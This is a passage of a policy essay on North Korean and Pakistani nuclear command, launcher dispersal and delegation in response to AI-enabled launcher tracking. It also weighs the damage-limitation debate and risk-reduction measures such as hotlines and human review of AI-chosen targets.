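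A missile base would be an obvious strategic object, and a launcher in the field might be one too. 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) interprets the provision on strategic objects as a reference to Kill Chain, South Korea's plan to strike first. *New N.Korea law outlines nuclear weapons use, including preemptive*, a Reuters report in Lincoln Daily News, says Kim cited Kill Chain as a sign that the situation was getting worse. This is good evidence that Kim worries about losing launchers. But Kill Chain is more than a decade older than South Korea's own reconnaissance satellites, and Kim was objecting to the plan to strike, however the South found its targets.

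Other parts of the law would make sense even if North Korea's launchers were impossible to find. A state losing a conventional war might want to use nuclear weapons to take the initiative, for the same reasons Pakistan would. *DPRK's Law on the Nuclear Forces Policy*, published by the South Korean diplomatic institute IFANS, describes the law as an attempt to entrench a war-fighting posture that had taken shape since the ruling party's congress in January 2021.

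Under the most striking provision, if an attack endangers the command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", following a plan decided in advance. Davenport interprets this as a way to deter an attack intended to kill the leadership, known as a decapitation strike. If Kim had been more worried about his missiles, he could have tied automatic retaliation to an attack on the missile force.

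### Who gives the order if Kim is dead

Kim's personal control of the arsenal also creates a weakness. As Cheon explains in a Nautilus Institute paper, a 2013 law already gave Kim the exclusive right to approve nuclear use. An enemy who killed him before he gave an order might therefore disable the whole arsenal without finding a launcher.

38 North's 2022 article describes several ways around this. In an automatic system, Kim prepares an order that goes out if he fears an attack will remove him. Under devolution, a successor chosen beforehand takes over. Under delegation, in the article's narrower sense, Kim decides to use nuclear weapons but leaves his officers some choice in how. Under pre-delegation, officers who lose contact with him can decide for themselves whether to use the weapons. A hybrid system would give that freedom only to units with short-range weapons and keep long-range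 missiles under Kim's control.

The automatic system suits a dictator best because nobody else holds power over the weapons. But it is rigid, and enemies may doubt that the order would get through. A designated successor could become a rival, or might decide after Kim's death that staying alive mattered more than retaliating. Pre-delegation requires trust in the generals, and Kim has replaced his senior commanders far more often than his father or grandfather did. 38 North concluded that the 2022 law came closest to the automatic system. Lee Sangkyu of the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses agrees in *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*, a commentary for APLN, a network of Asia-Pacific security specialists. Lee compares the law's provision with the Soviet Perimeter system and thinks calling it delegation would read too much into it.

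In May 2026, the South Korean government released North Korea's revised constitution, in which Article 89 now gives Kim command of the nuclear forces by virtue of his state office. In the translation in North Korea Leadership Watch's *DPRK Constitution 2026*, he also "may delegate authority over the use of nuclear weapons" to a state nuclear command body. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026), North Korea had never before mentioned delegation in connection with nuclear command.

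Analysts disagree about how new this is. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) argues that the clause almost certainly publicises wartime plans that have existed for years, and that the 2022 law already delegated authority. Lee and 38 North's earlier article found no such delegation in that law. Their reading of the text is stronger, because the law describes a strike planned in advance, which leaves nobody with a decision to make. *Quick Take* may still be right that secret plans for delegation already existed.

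Article 89 also does not authorize launcher crews to fire on their own. Kim can choose whether to delegate, and under the 2022 law he appoints the members of the command body. If they shared his bunker, one strike could kill them all. Suppose instead that they were elsewhere, and that separate attacks had independent 80% chances of killing Kim and the command body. The chance that nobody was left to give the order would fall from 80% to 64%. A crew cut off in the mountains would still have to receive that order, unless Kim had already given it the authority to fire and any codes it needed. The constitution does not address whether he can do so.

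The Institute for the Study of War nevertheless sees a connection with the launchers. North Korea has been spreading its nuclear weapons across more kinds of missile and more places. Units that move to remote areas to avoid destruction may lose touch with headquarters, and delegating authority would help keep them useful. This reasoning is plausible, but the Institute acknowledges that dispersal alone doesn't require delegation and that no one knows whether Kim would share his authority.

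The danger of the change depends on how far down the chain of command launch authority goes. Ellen Kim of CSIS warned in *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons* (2022) that automating command at lower levels would affect stability in a crisis. A committee in Pyongyang that can confirm what has happened is much less worrying than 50 launch crews that have lost contact with their commanders.

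### Solid fuel, new launch platforms and satellites

Kim Jong Un's 2021 list of weapons to develop included a solid-fuel ICBM, hypersonic weapons, reconnaissance satellites and drones, Gulf Times reports. Solid fuel makes a launcher harder to find and destroy, but North Korea may not have adopted it in response to AI tracking. It tested its solid-fuelled Pukguksong-2 in February 2017, two months before the Pentagon launched Project Maven, and solid fuel is also safer for crews.

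The railway launch of 2021 and the reservoir launch of 2022 are much stronger evidence. Firing a short-range missile from underwater in a reservoir is more expensive and awkward than firing it from a truck. Its main advantage is that an enemy watching the roads won't see it. The Arms Control Association, as noted earlier, linked this dispersal to South Korean plans to strike first. Fear of losing launchers is the best explanation in this case, though Kim could have had that fear without knowing anything about AI.

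At its party congress in February 2026, North Korea announced plans to increase its number of nuclear weapons, widen "the means and space for nuclear operation" and arm both surface ships and submarines with nuclear weapons, according to Arms Control Association's *North Korea Seeks Nuclear Recognition for U.S. Talks*. Kim also wants ICBMs that can be launched from underwater, according to Malay Mail (2026). A quiet submarine might hide a missile, if North Korea ever builds one. A surface ship is easier to find than a truck in a tunnel, so arming ships must have a purpose other than concealment, such as threatening more targets or raising the navy's standing.

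Kim's plans also include weapons that can hit enemy satellites and, according to the Lowy Institute, electronic warfare. Both would directly help the launchers. The timing suggests this may be one of their purposes, because South Korea had launched the last of its five reconnaissance satellites only three months earlier. But satellites also guide bombs and carry military communications, so North Korea would have reason to attack them in any war. The congress plans also include attack systems that use artificial intelligence.

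North Korea's reconnaissance satellites could in theory warn it of an attack. The country put one into orbit in November 2023 after two failures, and another launch failed in May 2024. At Lieber and Press's rate of 2.5 passes a day, a single satellite would leave an average gap of 9.6 hours between passes. The satellite might photograph bombers gathering at a base, which could persuade Kim to disperse his launchers or even fire first, but it can't warn of a missile already in flight. Lee describes North Korea's early-warning system as weak, so the country seems unable for now to launch on warning of a missile attack.

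### Drills and more warheads

North Korea has repeatedly rehearsed nuclear strikes on South Korean airfields, ports and command posts. 38 North's *North Korea’s Nuclear Doctrine* (2026) concludes that the drills demonstrate advanced skill in command, in checking that orders are genuine and in handling weapons during a war. That conclusion is too strong, because state media choose what to show, and a crew that performs well on a range may do badly when its radios are jammed. The ruling party seems to think more practice is needed, since its congress report promised a test run of an integrated nuclear crisis response system.

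North Korea's drills simulate strikes on the South Korean ports and airfields where American reinforcements would arrive. Such strikes fit a plan to avoid losing a conventional war, but they would also hinder the hunt for launchers, since many of the aircraft involved would fly from the same runways. The drills therefore don't help much in deciding whether North Korea is more worried about conventional defeat or about losing its launchers.

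North Korea's arsenal is growing. 38 North's July 2026 article estimates that the country has 60 to 100 weapons and can produce 7 to 18 more a year. At that rate, an arsenal of 60 would grow to between 95 and 150 within five years. In late November Kim said that production was expanding and called for tactical nuclear weapons "across multiple domains for different missions" (The Jerusalem Post's *North Korea's Kim calls for wider deployment of tactical nuclear weapons*).

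Extra warheads do little by themselves to protect an arsenal from tracking. An attacker who can destroy 90% of the launchers can still do so however many warheads are in storage. Extra launchers do help, but the 250 that state media showed in 2024 carry missiles with such a short range that they have to be near the border to hit much of South Korea, and allied drones could watch them there without crossing it. Kim would be unlikely to put so many launchers there if tracking were his main worry. He more likely wants to be able to hit many targets quickly at the start of a war.

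### Losing the launchers or losing the leader

The United States and South Korea threaten both North Korea's nuclear missile units and its leadership. Under a joint strategy that Lee (2022) summarises, the allies would respond to signs of imminent nuclear use by announcing a pre-emptive strike on the missile units with precision weapons and preparing American nuclear weapons for use. South Korea has a separate retaliation plan aimed at the leadership, and Lee presumes that the automatic-strike provision in the North's law is a response to it. The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through* reports that outside experts drew the same conclusion when the law appeared.

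Hyunseung Lee, a North Korean escapee who served in the army's special forces, makes the argument most forcefully. In *What Everyone is Missing About North Korea’s Reunification Strategy*, Lee (2026) writes that Kim fears a direct attack on himself more than military defeat or the collapse of the regime. On this view, the threat of automatic retaliation is meant to deter Washington and Seoul from trying such an attack, and outsiders can't know whether any such system exists. Lee's evidence is that Kim held talks with President Trump within months of three American aircraft carriers gathering near Korea in November 2017. This evidence is weak because Kim had also tested his largest missile that month and declared his nuclear force complete, so he may have felt strong enough to negotiate.

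The war in Iran gave Kim a new reason to worry when American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, at the start of the campaign. North Korea has written nuclear command into its constitution. Article 89, in the published translation, contains only the option to delegate that command, although the Pakistani newspaper The News reported in May 2026 that the constitution now required a nuclear strike if a foreign enemy assassinated Kim. The rule about automatic strikes dates from 2022, so the Iran war can't have caused it, but the war may have encouraged Kim to make the constitutional change.

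North Korea may even have found the Iran war reassuring about its mobile launchers. Iran's leader died at the outset, while many of the country's launchers survived the bombing. A government that drew the obvious lesson would worry more about its leader's bunkers than about its mobile launchers.

North Korea's public complaints fit this too. In early November 2026, its officials accused the United States and South Korea of rehearsing nuclear use in their exercises (Chung 2026, *North Korea slams US-ROK drills, accusing allies of rehearsing nuclear use*).

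None of this makes early use less likely. 38 North's 2022 article warns that if an automatic launch order might fail under the stress of war, use-or-lose pressure could dominate Kim's thinking in a crisis. Even if every launcher were hidden, he could feel that pressure because he feared losing the ability to give the order. Good tracking would give him a second reason to launch early, the fear of losing the launchers themselves.

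### Pakistan's command system

Pakistan set up its National Command Authority in 2000. This committee of ministers and military chiefs, chaired by the prime minister, decides on the development and use of nuclear weapons. Its secretariat, the Strategic Plans Division, is run by a general and manages the arsenal day to day. Pakistani officials say the Authority keeps central control of every weapon, including the short-range ones.

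A constitutional amendment in Pakistan in November 2025 created the post of commander of the National Strategic Command, which only an army officer can hold. The amendment strengthened the army's formal authority over the nuclear forces, but it is not evidence that the army has delegated any power to launcher crews.

Pakistan's nuclear command committee would be badly suited to launching on warning. Lee says that Pakistan's early-warning system is weak and suggests that this may limit its ability to run a nuclear command centre like those of the United States or Russia. An Indian BrahMos missile could arrive in about five minutes, which is hardly enough time to contact the committee's members.

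During the fighting with India in May 2025, Pakistan's military said that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, the committee that controls the country's nuclear weapons. The defence minister then denied that any meeting was scheduled. The announcement reminded India and the United States that the weapons existed and the denial eased tensions, but neither statement revealed whether any warhead had moved.

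The argument that Pakistan would delegate launch authority in a crisis rests mostly on deduction. Narang, as described earlier, expects Pakistan to loosen control early because it doubts that its communications would survive. Geography supports this view, because the crew of a short-range Nasr missile would have to wait close to an advancing Indian army. If the crew lost contact with headquarters, tanks could overrun it within hours, possibly before it received permission from Islamabad to fire.

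Pakistani officials, however, claim that control is centralized, and Mubarakmand has said that Pakistan keeps even its warheads in pieces. These statements carry limited weight because Pakistan would have reason to make them whether or not they were true. They reassure foreign governments that no colonel can start a nuclear war, although India is more likely to be deterred if it suspects that one can. Pakistan may intend a compromise in which crews receive complete weapons during a crisis but not the codes to fire them, but public evidence does not establish which arrangement it would use.

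### Battlefield missiles, submarines and the rocket force

Pakistan first tested the Nasr in April 2011, six years before Project Maven. The army chief, General Qamar Javed Bajwa, explained the missile's purpose in 2017, saying it had poured "cold water on Cold Start". Cold Start is an Indian plan to seize a strip of Pakistani territory quickly, before other countries could intervene and before Pakistan felt driven to use nuclear weapons.

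The Nasr is also strong evidence that avoiding tracking was not Pakistan's top priority. The missile has to operate near the front, and its garrison at Gujranwala is well within reach of Indian airborne radar. Pakistan made part of its force easier to track in exchange for a way to stop tanks. If it had feared launcher tracking above all, it would have spent the money on missiles that could stay in the hills of Balochistan.

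In an interview published in 2002, Khalid Kidwai, then head of Pakistan's Strategic Plans Division, said Pakistan might use nuclear weapons if India conquered a large part of its territory, destroyed a large part of its army or air force, strangled its economy or destabilised it from within. An Indian hunt for Pakistan's nuclear launchers could cross the threshold for military losses, but Kidwai did not list it separately.

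Fear of a disarming strike is easier to see in Pakistan's other weapons. When Pakistan tested the Babur-3 from underwater in January 2017, its military said the missile provided a second-strike capability. A missile at sea could let Pakistan retaliate even if India found and destroyed its launchers on land. But India had commissioned its first nuclear missile submarine the year before, and Pakistan may simply have wanted to keep up. Later that month Pakistan tested the Ababeel, which it is developing to carry several warheads. The military said the Ababeel was meant to protect Pakistan's missiles against India's growing missile defences, which threaten missiles in flight rather than their launchers.

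Pakistan was dispersing its aircraft and putting missiles on trucks long before India had satellites that could pick out a truck.

The most recent change came in August 2025, three months after the conflict with India, when Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif announced an Army Rocket Force Command for conventional missiles. This looks like a response to India's missile strikes on Pakistani air bases, since it would let Pakistan strike Indian bases in return without using nuclear weapons. Having an effective conventional option could also reduce the pressure on Pakistan to use nuclear weapons early.

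It could also make mistakes more likely, because India would have good reason to destroy rocket force launchers in a conventional war and might hit nuclear ones by accident. If Pakistan kept the two forces well apart, India could avoid the nuclear launchers, but it would also have fewer vehicles to search through to find them.

### The two records compared

In the table, "documented" means that a law, an official announcement or an observed event establishes the point. "Inferred" means that analysts deduced it from other evidence, and "unsupported" means that the public evidence discussed here doesn't establish it. The columns on motive cover the fear of losing launchers to an enemy that finds them by any means, with or without AI.

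| Response | North Korea: has it happened? | Is fear of losing launchers a reason? | Pakistan: has it happened? | Is fear of losing launchers a reason? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First use | Documented as an option in the 2022 law | Inferred from Kim's remarks on Kill Chain | Documented as an option in Kidwai's thresholds | Unsupported; invasion is the main stated concern |
| Launch on warning | Unsupported; early warning is weak | Unsupported | Unsupported; early warning is weak | Unsupported |
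| Delegation | Documented as an option since 2026; unsupported as a practice | Inferred; fear for the leader fits better | Inferred; officials claim central control | Unsupported; fear of losing communications fits better |
| Dispersal | Documented by rail and underwater launches | Inferred, with good evidence | Documented by mobile missiles and air force practice | Inferred, from a time before good Indian satellites |
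| Expansion | Documented | Inferred for launchers; unsupported for warheads alone | Documented over decades, though not in 2025 | Inferred for sea-based missiles |

The evidence that North Korea and Pakistan acted out of fear of losing launchers is strongest for dispersal, the most direct response the theory predicted. The more dangerous responses are less clearly linked to that fear. North Korea's delegation clause and both countries' options for first use would probably exist even without radar satellites.

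### What people in the region say about AI and launchers

South Korean writers discuss AI mainly as something their own side should use. 38 North's July 2026 article, drafted in Korean, urges South Korea to turn its defence programmes into an AI-driven "kill web" of low-orbit satellites, other intelligence systems and drone swarms. Software would combine the sensor data, recognise North Korean launchers automatically and cut the time between detection and attack to almost nothing. Faster software would not fill the two-hour gap between passes of South Korea's current satellites, though the drones might if they could survive over North Korea.

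The article also describes the 2022 law as lowering the threshold for nuclear use and allowing pre-emptive and automatic strikes. It doesn't address whether a working kill web would make Kim quicker to use those options. Lee Sangkyu's commentary connects the law to South Korea's strike plans but doesn't discuss AI, and Hyunseung Lee focuses on threats to Kim's life.

The closest Indian equivalent of that ambition is Lieutenant General Nagal's standard for a first strike, which calls for real-time tracking in all weather. Because of his former post, it carries more weight in Pakistan than a satellite brochure would. Pakistan's own statements concerned other dangers: Bajwa's remark about Cold Start was about an Indian invasion, and the military's explanation of the Ababeel was about Indian missile defences. A Pakistani planner who took Nagal at his word would have reason to scatter launchers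 sooner in the next crisis, even if Indian satellite passes were still hours apart.

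## Should states pursue this capability, and could its dangers be reduced?

Supporters of damage limitation argue that if deterrence fails and North Korea is about to fire its missiles, each ICBM launcher that the United States destroys first may save a city. Critics reply that having this capability makes such a war more likely. *Should the United States Reject MAD?* (Glaser and Fetter 2016), which shaped this debate for China's arsenal, concluded that the United States should stop trying to limit the damage China could do. (MAD is mutual assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other whoever strikes first.) Some of the paper's reasons are much weaker for a country with about ten ICBMs.

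### The case for

Glaser and Fetter argue that the prospect of losing even one city would deter almost any president from starting a war, but that a president who already expects a nuclear attack would much rather lose one city than ten. A capability can therefore be worth having even if no sensible leader would want to use it. Brookings (2019) similarly warns against reading the American preference for damage limitation as a plan to start a nuclear war.

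Limiting damage matters less once an attack is so large that the country might never recover. Glaser and Fetter put the smallest such attack at ten medium-sized warheads on ten cities. Ten 200-kiloton warheads on the largest American cities would effectively end economic activity in areas that produce over a third of the country's output. North Korea's ICBM force is near that level, so destroying half of it would leave the United States far better off.

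The capability might also weaken nuclear coercion. North Korea's ICBMs give South Korea and Japan reason to doubt that the United States would defend them at the risk of its own cities. If the United States could destroy most of those missiles, its promise to defend its allies would be easier to believe, and they would have less reason to build their own bombs. Green and Long see nuclear crises as contests in risk-taking, which favour the side that would suffer less in a full nuclear exchange. On this view, the capability needn't be reliable, because the opponent only has to think its rival might gamble on it.

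In a letter published with theirs, Kroenig adds that no nuclear state has ever made a military threat to force concessions from a state with a superior nuclear arsenal. There have been few nuclear crises, though, and a weaker state usually has other reasons to be careful.

### The case against

Glaser and Fetter describe how each side's precautions could escalate a crisis that neither wants to turn nuclear. If the weaker state starts to disperse its launchers and delegate launch authority, the stronger state has a reason to strike before those steps are complete, and may also mistake the dispersal for preparations to attack. In peacetime, an arms race would leave both states poorer and more suspicious.

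Green and Long see a contradiction in arguing both that American retaliation would deter China from using a few nuclear weapons and that fear of losing its missiles would push China into using them. Glaser and Fetter answer that deterrence would probably work but might fail if China was desperate. In that case, they argue, China would act sooner if its missiles were vulnerable, leaving less time to end the war. This answer is persuasive, and it applies at least as well to a government that fears being overthrown.

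A strike may also fail because leaders trust their intelligence too much. Glaser and Fetter's *Counterforce Revisited*, a 2005 article on smaller arsenals, gives two examples from Iraq. In 1991 the United States heavily bombed suspected nuclear, chemical and biological weapons sites, but inspectors later found that it had missed most of the real ones. In 2003 the United States opened the war by dropping four one-ton bombs on what it thought was a bunker with Saddam Hussein inside, but according to news reports there was no bunker.

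A simple example shows how much harm such a mistake could do. Suppose a president believes that a strike would destroy 90% of North Korea's ten ICBMs and that any survivor would be fired. Ignoring missile defences, one warhead would land on average after a strike. If the president waited, the expected number would be ten times the probability that North Korea was going to fire anyway, so striking looks better once that probability exceeds 10%. At 20%, the president would strike, expecting one warhead to land instead of two. But if the strike actually destroyed only half the missiles, five would land. The weak state in the earlier model had to be 80% sure of an attack before a full first strike made sense. The stronger side's threshold can be far lower because it expects to gain so much by going first.

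Even a fairly successful strike could make things worse. *Counterforce Revisited* points out that an opponent that had planned to fire a single weapon might respond by firing everything it had left. Warheads might also survive the destruction of their missiles, and the opponent could smuggle them abroad or lose them to terrorists. Glaser and Fetter therefore think that a full damage-limitation campaign would probably require invading and occupying the country. India could hardly occupy Pakistan, which has more than 240 million people.

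### From China to smaller arsenals

Glaser and Fetter expected China to win a long contest between hiding and finding. Green and Long accused them of the "fallacy of the last move", meaning that their analysis stopped at China's countermeasures and didn't consider the American response. Glaser and Fetter replied that China is rich enough to keep responding. It could, for example, build launchers that drive at 65 km/h across the Gobi Desert. In the 30 minutes before a warhead arrived, such a launcher could reach anywhere within 3,300 square km. The entire American ballistic missile force could then destroy only 8 to 20 launchers. This argument doesn't apply to North Korea, which has neither China's wealth nor a comparable desert. It applies somewhat better to Pakistan, mainly because India is less able than the United States to find launchers.

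Their argument that damage limitation would achieve little also depends on the size of the arsenal. In 2016 they estimated that 25 Chinese mobile ICBMs would survive an American attack and that 20 would launch successfully. If the United States fired two interceptors at each, and each interceptor had a 30% chance of success, about ten warheads would get through. On the same assumptions, about eight of North Korea's ten ICBMs would launch successfully if the United States didn't strike first. The 44 American interceptors would then stop all but about one on average.

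Against a force this small, interceptors might provide much of the protection without anyone having to find a launcher. That estimate is optimistic, because a decoy that fools one interceptor would probably fool the others. The interceptors also don't protect South Korea.

Glaser and Fetter argued that the United States and its allies could deter a large Chinese attack with conventional forces, without threatening China's missiles. The argument applies well to Korea, where the allies' conventional advantage is greater. But in South Asia, Pakistan threatens to use nuclear weapons early because of India's conventional strength, so India can't simply substitute that strength for nuclear deterrence.

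The danger of escalation also applies here, and it may be greater for a small force, which has fewer missiles to spare. Damage to political relations seems less important with North Korea, whose government already assumes hostile intent. But satellites that search North Korea also pass over China, and a Carnegie Endowment review concludes that new means of threatening North Korea's mobile weapons would probably make US-China relations less stable.

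Glaser and Fetter's *Counterforce Revisited* recommends treating damage limitation as insurance, not as grounds for a more assertive foreign policy, and says that invading a nuclear-armed adversary to change its government should be ruled out. This is the most defensible argument for an American capability against North Korea's arsenal. Defense Priorities' *The restraining effect of nuclear deterrence* observes that the United States hasn't behaved as if it were confident of disarming North Korea. India's case for a capability against Pakistan is weaker, since even the 90% success that Clary and Narang imagined would leave Pakistan with about five longer-range missiles.

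### Why surveillance is hard to restrict

The weaker state can't easily tell whether its rival wants the capability as insurance or is planning to attack. Green and Long write that many of the sensors needed for damage limitation are "indistinguishable" from those that armed forces buy for other purposes. Moving-target radar that can follow a missile launcher can also follow an armoured division. South Korea needs satellites to warn it of an invasion, and India needs them to watch its border with China. Civilian agencies use radar images to map floods. Even if the United States renounced damage limitation, it would still buy most of these satellites, and Green and Long expect China would doubt the promise.

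Arms control depends on the same sensors that can track mobile missiles. Treaties have traditionally protected "national technical means", chiefly the satellites each side uses to check the other's compliance. Extending that protection to new satellite constellations would help inspectors count missiles, but it could forbid the jamming a launcher crew might rely on in a crisis. Satellites can also help the weaker side by warning it of an attack, although this could tempt it to launch on warning.

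Software is even harder to restrict, because a rival can count satellites but can't inspect the programs that analyse their images. A limit on satellites would therefore have to be so low to prevent tracking that they would lose much of their value for other purposes.

### Measures that might help

In *The Standstill Conundrum*, Gottemoeller (2021), who was the chief American negotiator of the New START treaty with Russia, offers the broadest set of proposals. She predicts that within 20 to 25 years the major nuclear powers will all be able to find one another's retaliatory forces. Because they would all be vulnerable, they might agree to leave those forces alone. They could also exchange information, discuss ways to make the forces more survivable and improve direct communication between leaders. Limits on technology are another option, although she admits that their history "is not encouraging".

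This bargain suits relations among the United States, Russia and China better than those between the United States and North Korea. North Korea can't find American submarines, so it has no comparable restraint to offer. India and Pakistan are more evenly matched, but India would also have to think about China.

| Measure | Who would have to agree | Could anyone check? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
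| Pledge not to target retaliatory forces | Both rivals | Hardly; target lists are secret | Giving up damage limitation |
| Restraint in public plans for pre-emption | South Korea or India could act alone | The words, but not the plans | Less deterrence; political criticism |
| No drones or strikes near nuclear forces in a crisis | Both rivals, or the stronger one alone | Flights and strikes, but not use of satellite images | Shelter for conventional launchers too |
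| Hotlines | Both governments | Yes, with test calls | Very little |
| Human review of targets chosen by AI | The searching state alone | Not from outside | Minutes in which the target moves |
| Limits on tracking satellites | All the major space powers | Numbers, but not software | Weaker warning, verification and defence |
| Safer ways to hide and protect missiles | The hiding state alone | Partly | Money, and a rival's arsenal that lasts |

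Pledges not to attack certain targets work best for places that both sides can name. Under a 1988 agreement, India and Pakistan promised not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they exchange lists of these sites every January. The agreement covers reactors, enrichment plants and stores of radioactive material, but doesn't mention missile launchers. Pakistan could add its garrisons to its list, though this would reveal their locations to India. It couldn't list sites meant for hiding launchers, because they only work if India doesn't know where they are.

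South Korea could stop advertising pre-emption under Kill Chain, and an Indian government could publicly reject the hints of former officials about a first strike. Either could do so immediately. But South Korea dropped the name Kill Chain in 2018 while spending more on the weapons, so North Korea would have good reason to discount words alone. It might be more useful to declare that dispersing launchers in a crisis would not by itself count as preparation for an attack. This assurance would address one cause of the spiral that Glaser and Fetter describe, although it would be hard to believe once fighting had started.

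The two Koreas have tried limiting surveillance. Their 2018 military agreement set up no-fly zones along the border, which kept South Korean drones further from the North. South Korea suspended that part of the agreement in November 2023, the day after North Korea put its first reconnaissance satellite into orbit. India and Pakistan agreed in 1991 to keep combat aircraft at least 10 km from each other's airspace, but a radar with a range of 240 km can still reach far into the other country from that distance. Ordinary air-defence radar could easily monitor a wider zone.

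Limits on strikes would be harder for South Korea to accept, because most of the launchers within range of its airfields probably carry conventional warheads, and it would have to spare them while they fired. Pakistan could make such limits more practical by keeping its new conventional rocket force away from its nuclear launchers.

Hotlines are cheap and have already helped. Indian and Pakistani military chiefs of operations spoke by telephone on 10 May 2025, the day the two countries stopped fighting. But one side can stop answering, as North Korea did with South Korea's routine calls in April 2023. A leader might also use a call to gain time for an attack.

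Human review would catch some false alarms, and the searching state could require it without negotiating. In the earlier example, software searching North Korea raised 129 alerts. If an analyst needs ten minutes for each, a team of 20 would take more than an hour, by which time a launcher could be over 40 km away. Commanders would be under pressure to shorten the review when mistakes would be most dangerous. Review also makes a disarming strike more accurate, so the hiding state may not be reassured. Review would probably be most useful in a conventional war, if reviewers had to refer any possible nuclear launcher to a senior political leader before a strike.

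The hiding state can protect its missiles in ways that don't increase the risk of accidental war. Glaser and Fetter suggest surveying thousands of launch sites in advance and using jammers, disguises and launchers that can withstand a nearby explosion. These measures don't require leaders to decide faster, as launch on warning does, or give more people the power to fire, as delegation does. But North Korea and Pakistan may not be able to afford some of them. They also work against damage limitation, so the United States would have to accept that it couldn't destroy a North Korean arsenal protected this way.

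### Official commitments and talks in 2025 and 2026

Formal arms control has weakened. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that New START expired in February 2026 without a replacement and that the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to agree on a final document. It suggests that AI might be an easier subject for cooperation, because armed forces adopt technology slowly, so an agreement might stay relevant for years, and because negotiators could draw on commercial testing standards that are already partly public.

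In Beijing in May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in general terms to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Liu (2026) compared the two governments' accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and found that they meant different things by the phrase. According to a Carnegie Endowment paper, Mikhail Gorbachev and George H. W. Bush were more precise in 1990, when they defined strategic stability as removing the incentive to launch a nuclear first strike. Under that definition, a working system for disarming an opponent would be destabilising.

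After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). President Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Perry World House notes that governments readily reject the idea of an algorithm launching nuclear weapons but have not formally committed to renouncing it.

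Pledges of human control over nuclear launch don't cover AI that searches for an opponent's launchers. Software could find every launcher in North Korea, rank them and recommend a weapon for each, and the United States would still keep its pledge as long as a person ordered the strike. The understandings between Washington and Beijing also don't include North Korea, Pakistan or India.
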